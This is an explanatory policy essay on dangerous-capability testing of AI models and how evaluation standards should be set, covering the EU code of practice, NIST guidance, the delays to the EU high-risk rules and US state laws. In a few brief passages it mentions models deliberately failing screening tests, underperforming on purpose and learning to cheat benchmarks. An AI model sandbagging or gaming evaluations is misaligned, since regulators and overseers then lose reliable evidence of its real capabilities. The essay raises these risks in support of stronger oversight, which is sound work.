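The savings can be large, but they depend on the screen. Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous, a screen costs $10,000 per model, and a harder test costs $200,000 and is always right.

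| Screen | Models that take the harder test | Total cost | Dangerous models cleared, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $20.0 million | 0 |
| Flags 98% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones | 37 | $8.4 million | 0.2 |
| Flags 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones | 15 | $4.0 million | 4 |
| Flags every model | 100 | $21.0 million | 0 |

The third row shows what can happen if evaluators underestimate the models, for example by using poor prompts or tools. The earlier GPT-4 Turbo example showed that this is a realistic worry. Improving the harder test wouldn't help, because the four missed models never take it. The plan also looks like a success to anyone who sees only the costs. The last row shows a screen that has become too easy, as some biology benchmarks have, and now only adds to the cost.

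In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) state the assumptions behind clearing a model this way: evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, anyone who can do the dangerous task can also do the screening task, and evaluators have brought out the model's full ability. They think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because evaluators can study what attackers do and give themselves better access to the model than attackers have. They see no way at present to justify them for harm that an AI system causes on its own, because the system might take a route no person would think of or deliberately fail the screen.

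They want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. They think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, so the rule could stop much of the work on advanced models. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even without the power to halt development, because outsiders could then see which ones a safety claim depends on.

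Regulators could also check the screen by giving a random sample of cleared models the harder test. In the third row, testing 17 of the 85 cleared models would cost $3.4 million and have about a 60% chance of revealing at least one miss. This would bring the total to $7.4 million, still much less than the cost of giving every model the harder test.

### The European code of practice

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, or show compliance in another way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, a year after the rules took effect. The institute also publishes the part of the code that covers testing, the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

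Developers who sign the code commit to two levels of testing. Throughout a model's life, they run "lighter-touch" evaluations at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. These tests don't have to meet the code's standards of rigor, but the results can lead to broader or deeper testing. Before release, developers carry out a full assessment, whose evaluations must have internal validity (the result is not caused by a fault in the set-up), external validity (the result carries over to real use) and reproducibility. Developers must try at least as hard as likely attackers would to bring out the model's abilities, and they must try to reduce the risk that it underperforms on purpose. They must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless an early search finds none or the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process.

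The code specifies how developers choose, run and report tests, but it names no benchmark and sets no pass mark. It often requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods, which keeps the code from going out of date but leaves room for disputes about what qualifies. Leading developers do much of the research that defines the state of the art.

The exemption for models that are no riskier than an earlier one deserves the most scrutiny, because it lets developers use light tests to justify doing less testing. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the earlier model on "light-weight" benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, within a negligible margin of error, and there must be no other reason to expect more risk. On a 100-question benchmark with scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 7 percentage points, so two models could tie even if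 the new one is up to 14 points better. The code tells developers to allow a wide safety margin for such errors. If the AI Office enforces this, noisier benchmarks will make the exemption harder to get, which gives developers a reason to use larger samples.

The reporting rules are stricter. Developers must give the AI Office all results that bear on systemic risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder to show only flattering examples. They must update the report if new developments seriously undermine the validity of their tests. For their most capable models, they must also update it at least every six months, with some exceptions. However, if the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can release a model with an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later.

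### International and American guidance

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, completed its first guidance on good practice. *Best Practice* is for outside evaluators who run existing automated capability tests. It doesn't cover how to build tests or interpret results. It also leaves out propensity tests, attacks on safeguards and trials of how much AI helps people, which are among the tests that matter most for AI safety and include some that the field agrees on least.

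Within this scope, the network gives advice on design and reporting but prescribes no particular tests. It advises evaluators to define what they want to measure, explain why the test measures it, keep full logs, and compare the grades of AI judges with those of people. They should start with small runs to find faults before paying for a large one. The network also advises everyone to score answers the same way, though prompts may need to differ between models if the aim is to find out what each can do at its best.

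Some of this advice is hard to follow in a rough evaluation. The network recommends that evaluators adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another, and suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final test as a rule of thumb. If METR had divided its 38 tasks this way, about 8 to 11 would have been left for the final result, and the standard error would have risen from 8 points to between 15 and 18. The network also says researchers have yet to settle whether cheaper versions of evaluations are good practice and which steps evaluators with few resources should prioritize.

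In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also concentrated on methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft voluntary guidance in January 2026 on how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. It describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In another publication, NIST used 22 models and three benchmarks to show how better statistical methods can give more precise estimates of uncertainty. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out four stages for building an assessment suited to an organization's needs. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with "one-size-fits-all tests". In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments by February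 22, 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI improves what people can do.

NIST does specify the test in one program, the AI Technology Evaluation, which it launched in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the program grades models in selected areas on data that nobody else has. It will begin with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Secret data keep developers from training on the answers, so the test should stay useful for longer. But they also keep outsiders from reading the questions, which is how critics found the faults in the social bias benchmarks.

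### Why some people want standards early

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) called for evaluation standards before the AI Act's testing rules took effect. They argued that institutions were already basing decisions on evaluations, even though no standards existed to ensure the evaluations' quality. They wanted evaluations to have internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The code later required the first three.

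Standards let people compare results. If two developers use different tests, or the same test with different tools, nobody can tell from the results which model is safer. Regulators also need some common basis for treating companies equally.

Standards can also prevent selective reporting. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that governments may otherwise rely on incomplete or misleading results. If a developer runs five equally good tests of the same property, each with a standard error of 5 points, and publishes only the most flattering result, that result will on average be almost 6 points too favorable. Requiring developers to publish all five results would remove this bias, whichever tests they chose. Carro and colleagues likewise want more standardized concepts and reports, with room for different methods.

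The third argument is that evidence may have to hold up in court, as Apollo Research warned in 2024. A company could more easily challenge a decision to block its model if the regulator had invented the test for that case. However, Mougan and colleagues point out that EU regulators have some discretion in complex technical assessments that a court is no better placed to make. A regulator that followed published rules and kept good records might therefore be able to defend a decision even if experts disagreed about the test.

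All three arguments support common rules for reporting and procedure. Only comparability clearly requires everyone to use the same test, but identical scores on a bad test can make models look comparable when they aren't.

### What happened when EU standards were late

One reason to wait is that a standard can lock in a poor measure. Another is that writing a good standard takes longer than lawmakers expect. The EU's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which cover uses such as screening job applications, grading exams and assessing loans, show how serious the second problem can be. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, with technical standards to tell companies in detail how to comply. Following the standards is voluntary, but regulators presume that companies that follow them meet the corresponding legal requirements.

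The European standards committee did not finish in time, and Agent Liability EU also mentions late official guidance and a shortage of bodies able to assess compliance. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 (Euronews, 2025). The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the delay would ensure that "standards, specifications and guidelines" were ready first, according to see.mv's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

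For months, companies did not know which deadline to prepare for. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* explains that if negotiations had continued past August 2026, authorities could technically have enforced rules that lawmakers were about to postpone. An earlier version of the proposal, which CMS describes, would have started the rules six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were available. A delay by the standards committee would have automatically delayed the rules, up to a set of final deadlines.

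Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. The change was already in force when Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) came out on July 29, 2026, four days before the old deadline. The delay gives companies more time, but people whose job or loan applications go through stand-alone systems have to wait 16 months longer for the protections.

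This supports waiting to write detailed standards, but not waiting to regulate. The same law's testing rules for advanced general-purpose models took effect on time in August 2025, because developers could follow the code of practice instead of waiting for technical standards. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety chapter and finished in nine months. The comparison is imperfect because the experts wrote for an expected 5 to 15 developers, whereas the high-risk standards have to suit many industries. The experts also warned that the AI Act's computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, and rules meant for the largest companies might then be too demanding for some of the others. Even so, general testing requirements were ready much sooner than detailed technical standards.

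### State laws in the United States

Three American states have passed laws that also focus on what developers publish and report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage serious risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require safety frameworks from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, give them 72 hours to report an incident, and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

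Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and goes further on outside checks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

Requiring a developer to publish a framework exposes weak testing but doesn't necessarily improve it, since the developer writes the framework. Audits can check whether the developer did what it promised, but they depend on good auditors with enough access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* and regard the lowest as the best of current practice. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels was feasible when the paper was written. Unless methods improve quickly, the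 first Illinois audits won't be able to rule out such deception.

### Fixing the process first and the tests later

A middle course is to standardize reporting and procedure now, and to standardize particular tests only when the field is ready, for example when different methods of measuring the same thing agree. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audits, where auditors would follow a standard process but choose their own methods, and could set their own criteria instead of accepting the company's. This lets evaluators use a variety of methods, which a young field needs, and still lets outsiders see what each evaluator did.

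A company could follow every procedure and still use a test that measures the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. The process rules should therefore require the quick validity checks described earlier and a statement of what a model would have to do for the test to miss a danger. Even a rough evaluation could meet this requirement.

The rules should also require more rigor for results used to reduce scrutiny than for results used to increase it. A doubtful result from a quick test is enough reason to run a more rigorous one, but a developer who wants to skip outside evaluation or remove a safeguard should need much stronger evidence. The European code partly follows this principle, but its exemption based on lightweight benchmarks is a weak point.

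When regulators do adopt a particular test, they can give it an expiry date. People who want to keep the test then have to show that it still works, whereas normally those who want to drop it have to persuade everyone else that it has failed. If developers continue to release new versions every ten to twelve weeks, a one-year limit would cover four or five versions, enough to show a trend. Regulators could require both the old and new tests for the last version or two, so that people could compare results across the change.

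An expiry date alone isn't enough, because a test can fail within weeks if models reach the maximum score or learn to cheat. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. The code's duty to update reports is similar, but it relies largely on developers to recognize that their own evidence has weakened. A test could instead expire after a year or when an independent body finds a serious fault, whichever comes first.

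Process rules need reviews too because, like tests, they can stop being useful. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years. Reviewers will need evidence of whether the rules have helped, but GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* reports that AI standards often lack clear measures of success. For rules about testing, one measure would be how often more rigorous evaluations later overturned the results of quick ones.
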